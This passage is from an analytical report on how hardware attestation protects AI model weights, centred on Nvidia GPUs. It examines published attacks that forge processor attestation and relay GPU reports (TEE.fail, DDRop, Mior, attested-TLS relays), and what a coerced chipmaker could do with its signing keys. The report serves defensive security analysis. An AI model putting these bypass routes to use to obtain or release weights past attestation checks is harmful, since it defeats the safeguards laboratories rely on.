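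Customers of Red Hat's version can edit the policy that Trustee applies to Nvidia's claims. They also use a separate tool to load their own reference values for the confidential virtual machine. The laboratory can therefore specify exactly which software it wants in the virtual machine, but for the GPU's firmware it normally accepts whatever Nvidia has approved.

Independent code alone does not remove the dependence on Nvidia. *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces a third-party library that collects reports from Nvidia's GPUs and switches. This library too sends the reports to NRAS for the verdict. A company could write its own verifier, since the reports, certificates and RIM files are available, but it would still have to accept Nvidia's root and list of firmware.

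### When a service does not answer

If a network query fails, Nvidia's software tries again. If it keeps failing, the software stops and returns an error, according to a second Nvidia *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. Intel's service similarly returns no token if NRAS is unavailable. A long delay can also force the machine to start again, because the nonce may expire before the verdict arrives.

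The laboratory decides what to do about the error, since it sets the key server's policy. A system "fails closed" if a failed check blocks the action and "fails open" if the action goes ahead anyway. By default, Trustee denies requests that lack valid evidence. Nvidia's design for protecting a model on a customer's premises also requires systems to fail closed. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tells operators to test that expired or missing reference data stops attestation before the server releases a key, and that an outage of the key server stops the workload.

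People still have to get these settings and tests right. Red Hat's version of Trustee, for instance, has a "Permissive" profile whose policy allows every request. Red Hat recommends it only for development and testing, but a laboratory that left it in place would release keys regardless of the verdict.

Operators will be under pressure to make exceptions when expensive machines stand idle. Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets them restart or replace a virtual machine in an emergency but does not let them bypass the key server. If the repair changes a measured component, the key server withholds the key until someone reviews and registers the new measurement. That seems the right rule for model weights, since nobody can undo a wrong approval.

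An outage of Nvidia's services should not stop a model that is already running, since its virtual machine has the key. It becomes a problem when the machine restarts or the laboratory wants to add more machines. Somebody who blocks those services could therefore keep a data centre from starting new copies of a model, but would not obtain the weights that way.

### Offline sites and old revocation answers

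Some data centres have no internet connection, often for security reasons. For them, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores RIM files and revocation answers on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it.

RIM files are fairly easy to store because their contents do not change once Nvidia has signed them. According to a page on the IETF wiki, Nvidia's service gives no instructions on how long to keep a copy, so each customer chooses. But the certificates behind the files expire. In Intel's sample, those for the driver and VBIOS files expire in late 2027. When that happens, Nvidia advises moving to a newer version with valid certificates. Under the normal rules, then, an offline site can't keep using one firmware version indefinitely, even if it has examined that version carefully.

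Revocation answers go out of date much faster. Suppose Nvidia learns on Tuesday morning that a thief has copied a GPU's key, and it revokes the certificate at once. A verifier that stored a "good" answer on Monday evening may accept the stolen key until Tuesday evening. The thief needs only one successful attestation in that time to receive the model's decryption key.

To prevent this, the verifier can put a new nonce in each revocation query and check that the answer contains it. The result appears in Nvidia's token as `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches`. A stored answer can't contain a new nonce, so a verifier that reuses answers has to rely on their expiry times. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* documents a cache that keeps each answer for a period the customer chooses or until the answer's next scheduled update, whichever comes first. If answers last 24 hours, as in the sample, an offline site would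 need new ones delivered every day. Nvidia's public description of Trust Outpost does not give the lifetime of its stored answers.

If the data centre's operator controls the cache, a dishonest operator could hide that Nvidia has revoked a certificate. Somebody who can change the verifier's clock could make an expired answer look current. A user raised the first problem in *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, which asks Nvidia to recommend how often to refresh the data and who should control it. For weights, the laboratory is the sensible choice to control the cache, because it bears the loss if the data is out of date.

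The example revocation query in Nvidia's API documentation uses the options `-noverify` and `-no_nonce`, which turn off the signature check and leave out the nonce. It is only a demonstration, and Nvidia's verifier reports both checks in its verdict. But an administrator who copied the command into a working system would accept both forged and old answers.

Even a fresh answer from the revocation service can be trusted only if the key that signed it is secure. In Nvidia's sample, the service's certificate was valid for three years and contained a standard marker that exempts it from revocation checks. Without the marker, software would have to check that certificate by requesting another signed answer, which would need the same check, and so on. But a thief with the service's private key could keep signing acceptable answers until the certificate expired, unless customers blocked the certificate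 themselves.

### What a customer can replace today

Customers can do the calculations, set the policy and make the final decision themselves. They can also add their own restrictions, such as a list of permitted GPUs. But for the GPU's identity, revocation status and approved firmware, they still depend on signatures that only Nvidia can make.

| Check | Key behind it | Can the customer replace it today? |
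|---|---|---|
| The report contains the right nonce | None for the comparison; the attestation key signs the nonce | Yes, by running the verifier |
| The certificates lead to an accepted root | Nvidia's root key and the authorities below it | No |
| Nobody has revoked the GPU's certificates | The revocation service's signing key | No, but the customer can store answers and block further GPUs |
| The report's signature is valid | The GPU's attestation key | The checking program, yes; the key, no |
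| The reference values are authentic | Nvidia's RIM-signing keys | Only partly, by recording hashes from a GPU the customer already trusts |
| Nobody has revoked the reference values' certificates | The revocation service's signing key | No, but the customer can store answers and reject further versions |
| The measurements match | None | Yes, with a local verifier |
| The verdict is authentic | NRAS's token-signing key | Yes, by verifying locally |
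| The laboratory's policy allows release | None of Nvidia's; the laboratory controls the key server | Already in the customer's hands |

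## What a valid report proves when the chipmaker is honest

Suppose Nvidia is honest, nobody has stolen its keys, and a GPU's attestation report passes every check. The laboratory then knows that somebody signed a set of measurements together with the laboratory's own nonce, using a key certified under Nvidia's root, and that Nvidia has approved those measurements. If the signing key has also stayed inside its chip, a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware produced the report after the laboratory chose the nonce.

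A valid report rules out counterfeit GPUs, replayed reports and firmware that Nvidia never released, but a laboratory needs to know more than that before it hands over the decryption key for its weights.

| What the laboratory wants to know | Does a valid GPU report show it? | What else the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine | Yes, if its keys have stayed in the chip | Nothing |
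| The GPU runs approved firmware in confidential mode | Yes, at the moment of signing | Nothing |
| The firmware has no flaws or hidden functions | No | An audit of the code |
| The GPU is attached to the confidential virtual machine that is asking for the key | No | The processor's attestation and trustworthy software in the virtual machine |
| The virtual machine runs the intended program | No | The processor's attestation and the laboratory's own reference values |
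| The decryption key will go to the machine that produced the reports | No | A link between the reports and the encrypted connection |
| The machine is in a secure building | No | Evidence of its location or owner |

### Flaws in approved firmware

Nvidia may have missed mistakes in firmware that it approved, and customers can't search closed firmware for them. The clearest examples come from AMD's processors, which use a feature called SEV-SNP to protect confidential virtual machines, including those with an Nvidia GPU.

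Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, attacked the chip's internal network, which carries requests between the processor's parts and memory. They misconfigured it so that AMD's security processor set up the memory protections incorrectly. The attack used only software and let them read and change a victim's memory and forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, AMD relied on the server's start-up firmware to lock the network's settings, although AMD's own threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which appears to cover the same flaw, attributes it to a missing check in the security processor's firmware. AMD had written and signed that firmware, so a processor running it would have passed attestation before anyone knew of the flaw.

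In 2024, Google researchers found that AMD's processors used an unsuitable hash function when checking the signatures on microcode updates, so an attacker with administrator rights could load microcode that AMD had never signed.

An honest vendor can fix such flaws once it learns of them, and customers can then refuse the old versions. The laboratory is exposed until that happens. A function that somebody deliberately hid in the firmware would also pass attestation, because the approved hash would cover it.

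### Why the GPU's report depends on the processor

Published descriptions of the GPU's report mention no field that identifies the computer the GPU is installed in. The encrypted session between the GPU and its driver links the GPU to that computer, but the laboratory isn't part of the session. It has to trust the software in the confidential virtual machine to use the same GPU that signed the report.

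The laboratory trusts that software because the processor has attested to it. If the processor's attestation is false, the software could be anything, including a program that requests a report from a GPU in another building and presents it as its own.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues did this in practice in 2025, in *TEE.fail*. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and one of its memory modules, and used it to record the encrypted traffic. The set-up cost under $1,000 and used second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000.

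The attack exploits the deterministic encryption that Intel's server processors use for memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is the same both times, so an observer who can't decrypt the traffic directly can still recognise repeated values. While the processor made a signature, the researchers matched the values it read from memory against a table of possible values and worked out the signing key.

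They obtained the key that Intel certifies for each individual processor, which plays much the same role as Nvidia's device key. With it, they certified their own attestation keys and signed whatever reports they liked for TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. Checking for missing updates would not have helped, because the processor they took the key from had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully trusted machine.

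Chuang and colleagues then attacked dstack, a software kit from Phala Network for running applications in Intel's confidential virtual machines. They forged the processor's report and passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no hardware protection. Nvidia's signature was genuine, and presumably the measurements were too, but the GPU that signed them was not running the applications.

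If an attacker used the same method against attested key release, the key server would send the decryption key to an ordinary machine whose owner can read everything on it. The attacker would need a genuine GPU to answer the key server's nonce, but could own or perhaps rent one. The processor whose key was extracted could be outside the data centre that the laboratory chose, unless the laboratory accepts only particular processors.

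Chuang and colleagues recommend listing individual processors known to be in physically secure places, and the laboratory could list its GPUs in the same way. These lists help, but much less if the thief controls the listed machines. A dishonest customer who hosts the laboratory's model could take the key from an approved processor and get the GPU report from an approved GPU in the same room.

The all-or-nothing rule in the IETF draft by Kostal and colleagues is the right requirement. But if the evidence that the processor and GPUs belong together comes from the processor's side, someone with a stolen processor key can forge that evidence too.

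Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. This would stop an honest virtual machine from using an unverified GPU, but a dishonest one could still make the substitution by forwarding a report from a GPU it never uses.

### When a genuine processor signs a false measurement

A user on Nvidia's developer forum asked in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran* whether the GPU's report could also identify the program or model the GPU was running. The measurements described so far do not include that information, so a GPU that serves the laboratory's model and an identical GPU that runs a program for copying weights could produce matching reports.

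The laboratory has to get this information from the processor, which hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine and signs the hash, called the launch measurement. The laboratory compares this measurement with the value for the software it intends to run, and in NVIDIA's reference design, attestation fails if the two differ.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) showed how to falsify the launch measurement without stealing any key. The attack uses an interposer that drops selected writes to memory. Intel's and AMD's server processors can confirm that memory is encrypted, but not that it holds the latest value, a property called freshness. After a dropped write, the processor reads the old data, decrypts it correctly and continues.

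The parts for each DDRop interposer board cost $159 when bought for ten boards, excluding labour and development. An attacker must control the server's system software and needs one short visit to install the board. The rest of the attack happens in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers, including the one in TEE.fail, only observed memory traffic and had to slow the memory down. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first to interfere actively with DDR5, the type of memory in current cloud servers. It runs at full speed, so operators are less likely to notice it.

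On an Intel server, De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. The processor then issued the virtual machine a valid attestation report containing the false measurement. A virtual machine with a back door could therefore pass as the one the laboratory had approved. Turning on Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode does not prevent this forgery.

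They also attacked somebody else's virtual machine. In Intel's default mode, they switched on its debugging feature, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original data. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. The virtual machine kept running, and its attestation status did not change. This may be the worse result for a laboratory, because the virtual machine could be exactly the one it approved, and the attacker could wait until the weights were inside.

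The interposer also works against AMD's SEV-SNP, but the attestation reports forged with it were for Intel's TDX. Other researchers have forged reports on AMD's processors without touching the hardware.

*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack that redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so part of the protection never starts. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the malicious machine's reports then described the harmless software. In tests on one processor model, the team also read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The attacker has to control the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, as a cloud operator normally does.

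Two other attacks from 2026 affect secrecy and integrity more than the reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data that AMD's processors leave in a cache, including a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a malicious hypervisor could make the security processor work with outdated data and lose a virtual machine's recent changes.

A list of approved processors does little against DDRop or Mior, because the signature still comes from an approved processor. Revoking a certificate also helps little unless someone finds out which machine is misreporting its software. The laboratory can counter Mior by requiring patched firmware, but to counter DDRop it mostly has to keep attackers away from the memory modules.

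### Sending the key to the wrong server

Even if both reports are genuine, the decryption key has to reach the machine that produced them. Many confidential computing systems use attested TLS for this. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. In its opening exchange, the handshake, the server normally presents a certificate with its name and proves that it has the matching private key. Attested TLS ties attestation evidence to the encrypted connection.

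*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal called TLS-a, in which attestation evidence replaces the usual certificate. The client learns how the server is configured but loses the certificate's proof of which server it is. An attacker on the network can therefore divert the connection to a different server. If that server runs the same software on genuine hardware, its evidence passes.

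The harm from diversion depends on the server that receives the connection. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they own, argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible. A connection diverted to an equally secure server might leak nothing. But the AMD attacks weaken this argument, because a hostile operator could use software alone to read the data on a server that still has the flaws. Proof of ownership would also help against these attacks if the laboratory has good reason to trust the owner.

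In a relay attack, the client checks evidence from the legitimate server but encrypts its data to the attacker. *TLS and TEEs*, an account from the Cocos AI project, reports that Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet presented such attacks to an IETF working group in January 2026. They had used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They concluded that all current systems that attest during the handshake were vulnerable, including Cocos AI, Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection and that none prevented relay attacks.

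*TEE Anchor* assesses some of these bindings more favorably. It distinguishes weak designs, which include only a nonce in the processor's report, from robust ones, which include data specific to the connection, such as the server's certificate. The disagreement may depend on whether the attacker is assumed to have the server's private key. Including the certificate stops an attacker from substituting another key, but doesn't stop one who has a copy of the right key.

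The one officially numbered vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, fits this reading. SC Media mentions it alongside Meta's and Edgeless Systems' products, but NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. It describes an attack in which the attacker may first extract the temporary private key for the TLS connection. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists the attack as complex and requiring local access. The weakness is real, but a remote attacker could not simply use it to collect model weights.

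One possible remedy is to attest after the handshake, when both sides already share a secret. According to *TEE Anchor*, this should prevent relay attacks. The IETF draft *Intra-handshake Attestation* (Sardar et al., September 2026) compares the bindings proposed for use during the handshake. Its formal models are public, so others can rerun the analysis.

A key server that doesn't use attested TLS still has to solve the same problem. It could, for example, encrypt the decryption key with a public key that the virtual machine has just generated and included in the processor's report. Only the holder of the matching private key could recover the decryption key. But this too relies on the processor to keep that private key secret and to report accurately on the software that generated it.

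### The vendors' answer to physical attacks

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a brief response to TEE.fail, says AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day, repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Nvidia takes much the same position.

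The vendors used weaker encryption so that they could protect more memory. An earlier version of Intel's technology for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version supports a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues call for research into encryption that is both strong and practical at that size. They also report Intel's view that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors, so the weakness will last as long as those processors are in use.

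Vendors sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and could let an attacker run their own code on the security processor. AMD placed it outside the threat model but still issued fixes, some of them in December 2025.

The vendors offer protection on the condition that the server is in a secure place, but the attestation report does not show whether it is. A processor in a guarded data centre and the same model in an attacker's workshop can produce equally valid reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, distinguishes between protecting a running program, proving what the program is, and proving who has physical custody of the machine. Current attestation handles only the first two.

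Customers often buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who might get the brief access that DDRop requires, including technicians, contractors and anyone who handles the server in transit. They also mention governments, which could compel access.

The vendors' answer seems reasonable for a laboratory that runs its model in its own guarded building. The guards keep out people who might tamper with the hardware, and attestation adds a defence against intruders who come in over the network. The answer is much weaker when the model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer may be the attacker and has plenty of time to open the server. The few hundred dollars that an interposer costs would hardly deter someone from stealing a model that cost tens of millions to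 train.

After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects that had let anyone with a valid report join began checking where the hardware is or admitting only known processors. These measures address the right problem, but a proof of location must also come from a trustworthy source.

### Which keys failed, and what the vendors have fixed

None of these attacks extracted a key from an Nvidia GPU, and there appears to be no public report of anyone doing so. TEE.fail extracted an Intel processor's certification key and used it to get a borrowed GPU report accepted. DDRop, Fabricked and Mior broke the protections around processors, and the attested TLS attacks exploited how systems connect evidence to a channel.

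| Attack | What failed | What the attacker gained | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (2025) | Memory encryption on Intel and AMD processors | An Intel key for forging reports; secrets from virtual machines | None for the encryption in existing processors |
| DDRop (2026) | Freshness of memory on Intel and AMD processors | False launch measurements and access to memory on Intel TDX | Intel's stronger integrity mode blocks the debugging attack but not the forgery |
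| AMD microcode flaw (2024) | AMD's signature check | The ability to load unauthorised microcode | AMD has issued updates |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD's set-up of memory protection | Access to memory and forged reports | AMD has issued or scheduled firmware updates |
| Mior (2026) | AMD's set-up of memory protection, through a separate flaw | Access to memory and forged reports | AMD firmware dated August 2026; platform update planned for December |
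| Skyfall (2026) | Clearing of data from AMD's cache | Secrets from virtual machines | AMD microcode dated August 2026; platform update planned for November |
| Attested TLS relay (2026) | The link between evidence and connection | Data meant for the attested server | For Cocos AI, the affected versions end before 0.9.0 |

According to The Hacker News, AMD's planned dates are for delivering the firmware update to server makers. Each operator then has to install it, and the laboratory has to refuse machines that lack it. Until both happen, the old firmware can remain in service.

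The GPU has a better record partly because of how it is built. TEE.fail and DDRop need a memory module that an attacker can unplug, while the H100's main memory sits in the same package as the processor. Adding an interposer there would mean working on the chip package itself, which is much harder. This design protects against a cheap attack on the memory bus, but not necessarily against other ways of reading a key, such as measuring the chip's power use or taking it apart.

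The absence of a published break may also reflect how little outsiders can study. Intel and AMD publish detailed specifications for their confidential virtual machines, and academic teams have attacked them for years. Nvidia's design is newer and largely closed, and the researchers who wanted to defeat its attestation had an easier target in the processor next to the GPU. The absence is therefore only modest evidence that the GPU's keys are safe from a well-funded attacker.

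## What control of the chipmaker's keys would allow

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published in October 2025, sorts attackers into four classes: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer. The last class includes anyone in the manufacturer's supply chain who can copy the private keys stored in the hardware. It also includes attackers "with a very high power to coerce suppliers", which in practice mostly means states.

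Vendors leave this class of attack out of their threat models. ANSSI explains that confidential computing assumes the manufacturer's hardware and firmware are sound, so an attack by or through the manufacturer is out of scope even when a state is behind it. ANSSI was discussing processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, but confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs depends on the same assumption. When ANSSI wrote, nobody had evaluated the Intel, AMD or Arm platforms under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, and customers relied on the vendors' documentation and on researchers who look for flaws. ANSSI advises users who fear their cloud provider to choose a provider they trust or buy their own hardware. It offers users who fear the manufacturer little beyond a warning to consider the whole supply chain when the data is highly sensitive.

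Researchers usually assume that the chipmaker can be trusted, too. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that doesn't require trust in the infrastructure provider or the host's operating system, but it lists Nvidia's attestation among the trusted components. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for a verifier, assumes that the certificate system behind hardware roots of trust is secure. This is normal practice, since every security argument depends on some assumptions, but the results don't apply if a state controls the chipmaker.

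### Why a consistent lie passes

Let *x* stand for everything the verifier examines about a GPU: the attestation report with its nonce, the certificates, the revocation answers and the reference values. The verifier runs *m* checks, *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, and accepts only if all of them pass:

Accept(*x*) = *c*₁(*x*) AND *c*₂(*x*) AND … AND *c*ₘ(*x*)

Each check either tests a signature or compares two items in *x*. Every signature traces back to a key that Nvidia holds or has certified, and the comparisons use values that those signatures cover. The only item from outside is the nonce, which the key server sends to whichever machine makes the request.

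Now let *x*₀ be the evidence from a genuine GPU, and *x*₁ the evidence that a lying Nvidia prepares for a machine of its choice. Nvidia can create the keys, certificates and signatures in *x*₁ by the same procedure that it uses for real products, and it already knows which measurements will pass. The numbers in *x*₁ differ from those in *x*₀, but the numbers from two genuine GPUs differ in the same way. So for any test *T* that looks only at the evidence,

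Pr[*T*(*x*₁) passes] = Pr[*T*(*x*₀) passes]

A test that rejected the false machine half the time would also reject half of all genuine GPUs. Adding another check that relies on Nvidia's keys doesn't help, because the new check is another *T*. For example, if the laboratory asked Nvidia for a signed list of every GPU it had sold, a dishonest Nvidia would add the false machine to the list.

The argument holds only if the lie is consistent, and a careful customer might catch a vendor that issued two certificates with the same serial number. The argument also covers only tests on *x*. A laboratory that recorded a GPU's public device key when it bought the GPU has information from outside *x*, and a newly invented identity would not match that record. The processor's report is also outside *x*, since Intel or AMD vouches for the key that signs it. Nvidia could also tell different customers contradictory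 things, although they would have to compare what they were told to find out.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that nothing in the design of attestation prevents a spy agency and a manufacturer from jointly producing valid attestations for a process of their own. The paper adds that this ability would let them slip a false protected environment into a network, perhaps without detection, but would not necessarily let them decrypt a genuine one that is already running.

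### An eight-GPU server

In one hypothetical case, a laboratory's key server is about to release the decryption key for a model's weights to a server in a commercial data centre, which has eight Hopper GPUs and an Intel processor. Nvidia (2025) supports assigning the eight GPUs, and the four switches that connect them, to a single confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, according to Nvidia's announcement of the feature. If each device sends its own report, the key server receives thirteen, twelve from Nvidia's devices and one from the processor.

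Twelve Nvidia attestation reports give more protection than one against a thief who has extracted the key from a single GPU, but no more against somebody who controls Nvidia, because all twelve depend on trusting that company.

The processor's report, however, is an obstacle to somebody who controls only Nvidia. If the report is accurate, the decryption key goes to the laboratory's own software in a genuine confidential virtual machine, where that person can't read it. But the software then has to send the weights to the GPUs, which exposes them to anyone who controls a GPU or successfully impersonates one.

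An attacker who can forge the processor's report has much less need for Nvidia's keys, because a genuine report from somebody else's GPU can be enough, as TEE.fail showed. Control of the keys is therefore most useful against a laboratory whose processor reports the attacker can't forge, or one that accepts only GPUs on its own list.

### False devices and copied ones

Somebody who can certify false devices can create identities for GPUs that don't exist. In the example, the attacker also needs control of the host, because the hypervisor decides which devices the virtual machine sees. The false GPU doesn't have to be a physical card, so nobody has to open the server. If the software divides the model evenly, each GPU receives about an eighth of the weights, so the attacker needs eight false GPUs to collect all the weights at once, and can certify as many as needed.

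Whoever has this power can use it against every customer that trusts Nvidia's root and keeps no list of its own. More than one key may give this power. Nvidia lists issuing authorities numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17 for its Vera Rubin switch tray, and the gaps may mean that there are or will be more. If GPUs have a similar arrangement, control of any one authority's key would be enough.

The laboratory receives the false certificate and can keep it, but it looks like every other certificate. Only Nvidia's production records would show that no such chip ever left the factory. Nvidia could check the certificate against those records if it were honestly investigating a theft, but presumably wouldn't if it had been coerced.

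Researchers have done something similar on a small scale, using only one key that Intel had certified. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how the researchers behind an attack called WireTap extracted this signing key from an Intel processor in under 45 minutes, with less than $1,000 of hardware. They used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and the network sent them its consensus seed, a secret that its trusted nodes share. Chuang and colleagues later obtained Secret Network's master key by attacking a single node, which was enough because all the nodes share that key. Model weights are vulnerable in the same way because every server that runs the model holds the same ones, so an attacker has to succeed only once.

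Copying a real GPU's secrets is more useful against a careful laboratory than inventing an identity. If the key server accepts only eight particular GPUs, it will reject an invented identity but accept a copy of a real one. It is unclear whether Nvidia could make such copies for its GPUs. Keeping copies of device secrets seems common among processor makers. *TEE Anchor*, which covers Intel, AMD and Arm, assumes that the vendor knows a processor's attestation key or the secret behind it. AMD also offers cloud providers an alternative signing key for their machines, derived from a seed that AMD keeps for each provider. Anyone who controlled that service could presumably sign reports for all of a provider's machines. The customers at risk could therefore range from the owner of one chip to everyone whose secrets the vendor has kept.

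*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that uses an outdated version of the firmware to extract the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD, like Nvidia, ties the attestation key to the firmware, but an attacker with the seed can calculate the key for the newest version, so a machine with vulnerable firmware can pass as fully updated.

An attacker who controls the host and has a copy of a GPU's secret could impersonate the GPU at the start of the next session and relay the work to the real one. The model would still run, and the attacker could read the weights as they passed through. Collecting all the weights in one session would require the secrets of all eight GPUs. A copied secret would not let the attacker decrypt old recordings of the traffic between the GPU and its driver, because each session also uses fresh random secrets.

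Using this power would leave almost no trace. The certificate is real and belongs to an existing chip that the laboratory expects to see. The only clue might be that the same GPU appears in two places at once, which nobody would notice unless both attestation reports reached the same customer. If someone did notice, Nvidia would have to revoke the genuine GPU along with its copy.

### Hostile firmware and the list that approves it

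Somebody who can sign firmware as Nvidia can run their own code on genuine GPUs, next to the readable weights.

On its own, though, this power would probably fail against the eight-GPU server. The GPU measures hostile firmware like any other, and the hash wouldn't match the reference values, so the key server would refuse the machine. Changing the firmware after the weights are loaded should not work either, if the change requires a reset. Gu and colleagues describe a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the host can see it.

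The attacker also needs a way to install the firmware. Part of it is in flash memory on the card, and a hostile host may try to rewrite that part. The signature check is meant to prevent this, but an attacker who can sign firmware would pass it. The GSP's firmware normally arrives with the driver, inside the confidential virtual machine. To replace it, the attacker would have to get the laboratory to accept a hostile driver package, for example as an ordinary update.

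The attacker would then have to get the weights out. Nvidia's confidential modes don't support direct reads of GPU memory by network cards, so stolen data would normally leave through the host, and the attacker would need someone or something there to collect it.

Of the seven powers, signing hostile firmware leaves the best evidence, because the firmware is a file with Nvidia's signature, and a customer who archives driver packages will still have it years later. Encrypted firmware is hard to examine, but an unusual hash may be enough to raise suspicion. If the attacker puts the code into a public release, every customer who updates is exposed, and any of them might find it. Researchers are less likely to find a version made for one target, but it is harder to explain if they do.

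False reference values alone would let an attacker make a firmware version's hash match the list, but the GPU would still run only signed firmware. The attacker could approve an old signed version with a known flaw, if the chip's protection against old firmware lets it start. Everyone who downloads the altered list would accept that version. The list is also a signed file, so customers who keep copies could compare them and discover that one of them had received a different list.

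The two powers together are much more dangerous. The eight GPUs would be genuine, with real device keys, and would correctly report the hash of the firmware they were running. The processor would correctly report the laboratory's own software. All thirteen reports would be true, and only Nvidia's approval of the hash would be false. A laboratory that listed its GPUs, guarded its processors and checked every report itself would still hand over the weights.

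An attacker might well get approval for both a device and its firmware from one organisation. Nvidia's Device Identity Services runs the certificate system for the company's devices and also publishes the certificates for signing one of its formats of reference values. It therefore seems to be responsible both for identifying genuine devices and for authenticating some of the lists of approved firmware, although Nvidia may keep the keys strictly apart internally.

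### Revocation answers and verdicts

Whoever controls the revocation service can falsely report a key as "good" or "revoked". A false "good" helps only an attacker who has a stolen key, because it can keep that key in use after Nvidia should have retired it. The service answers each query separately, so it could return "good" to the laboratory in the example and "revoked" to everyone else. It signs both answers, so two customers who compared them would have proof that something was wrong.

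A false "revoked" status would stop the eight-GPU server from getting its key the next time it restarted, but would not expose any weights. The same could happen to every other customer that checks revocation. A state might want this as a sanction, or to hold back a rival's data centres in a crisis. The victims would notice immediately, but might take a while to work out whether it was an attack or an outage.

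The power to issue false verdicts affects only customers who rely on Nvidia's cloud verifier, including those who leave the usual key server on its default setting. For them it is the easiest power to exploit, because the attacker could approve any report, however implausible, without a false certificate. The report could come from a fake GPU, or from a genuine one that the host has switched to the developer setting, which turns the protections off. Nvidia notes that GPUs in that setting accept work without waiting for the customer to mark them as ready. It also says that attestation will expose the setting, but a false verdict would hide it.

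The power to forge verdicts is also the easiest to take away. If the laboratory checks the raw reports with a local verifier, a false verdict has no effect. Even a laboratory that uses the cloud verifier can keep the reports and check a sample of them later, which would reveal any forged verdict over bad evidence in the sample. Discovery would come too late for weights already released, but the risk of it might deter an attacker who hoped to use the method again.

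### Changes to the chip

The last power is to alter the chip's design. A hidden circuit might copy data from memory, weaken the random numbers used to generate keys, or accept firmware signed with a second, secret key. Measurements cover firmware and settings but not circuits, so the attestation report would stay the same. Allen and colleagues point out that customers cannot rule out such changes in the processors or the attestation system itself.

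An attacker who wants to alter the chips has to start years before they go on sale and get the change past the engineers who design and test them. Someone at the foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, might be able to alter only some chips. ANSSI puts foundries in the same class of attacker as the manufacturer. A change to the design would affect every GPU of that generation, including those the state's own companies and ministries use. Another country that found the flaw could also exploit it.

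A hidden circuit leaves permanent evidence in every chip, but very few organisations could find it among billions of transistors. Nvidia might not be able to repair it with an update, in which case customers might have to replace the hardware.

### Which powers are enough

The table assumes that the processor's report is honest and that the attacker has one power at a time.

| Power | Can the key server wrongly approve a GPU? | Can it expose weights on a genuine GPU? | What the attacker still needs |
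|---|---|---|---|
| Certify false devices | Yes, unless the laboratory lists its GPUs | No | Control of the host, or physical access |
| Copy device secrets | Yes, even if it lists them | Not inside the GPU, but on the way to it | Control of the host, or physical access |
| Sign hostile firmware | No, the hash doesn't match | Yes, if the key server accepts the hash | False reference values, a way to install the firmware and a way to get the data out |
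| Approve false reference values | Only with firmware that the GPU already accepts | Only if that firmware has a usable flaw | An old flaw, or hostile firmware |
| Falsify revocation answers | Only if a device key has already leaked | No | A stolen key |
| Issue false verdicts | Yes, if the laboratory uses Nvidia's cloud verifier | Yes, if the GPU is in the developer setting | Control of the host |
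| Alter the chip design | The GPU is genuine and passes | Yes | Years of preparation and a way to get the data out |

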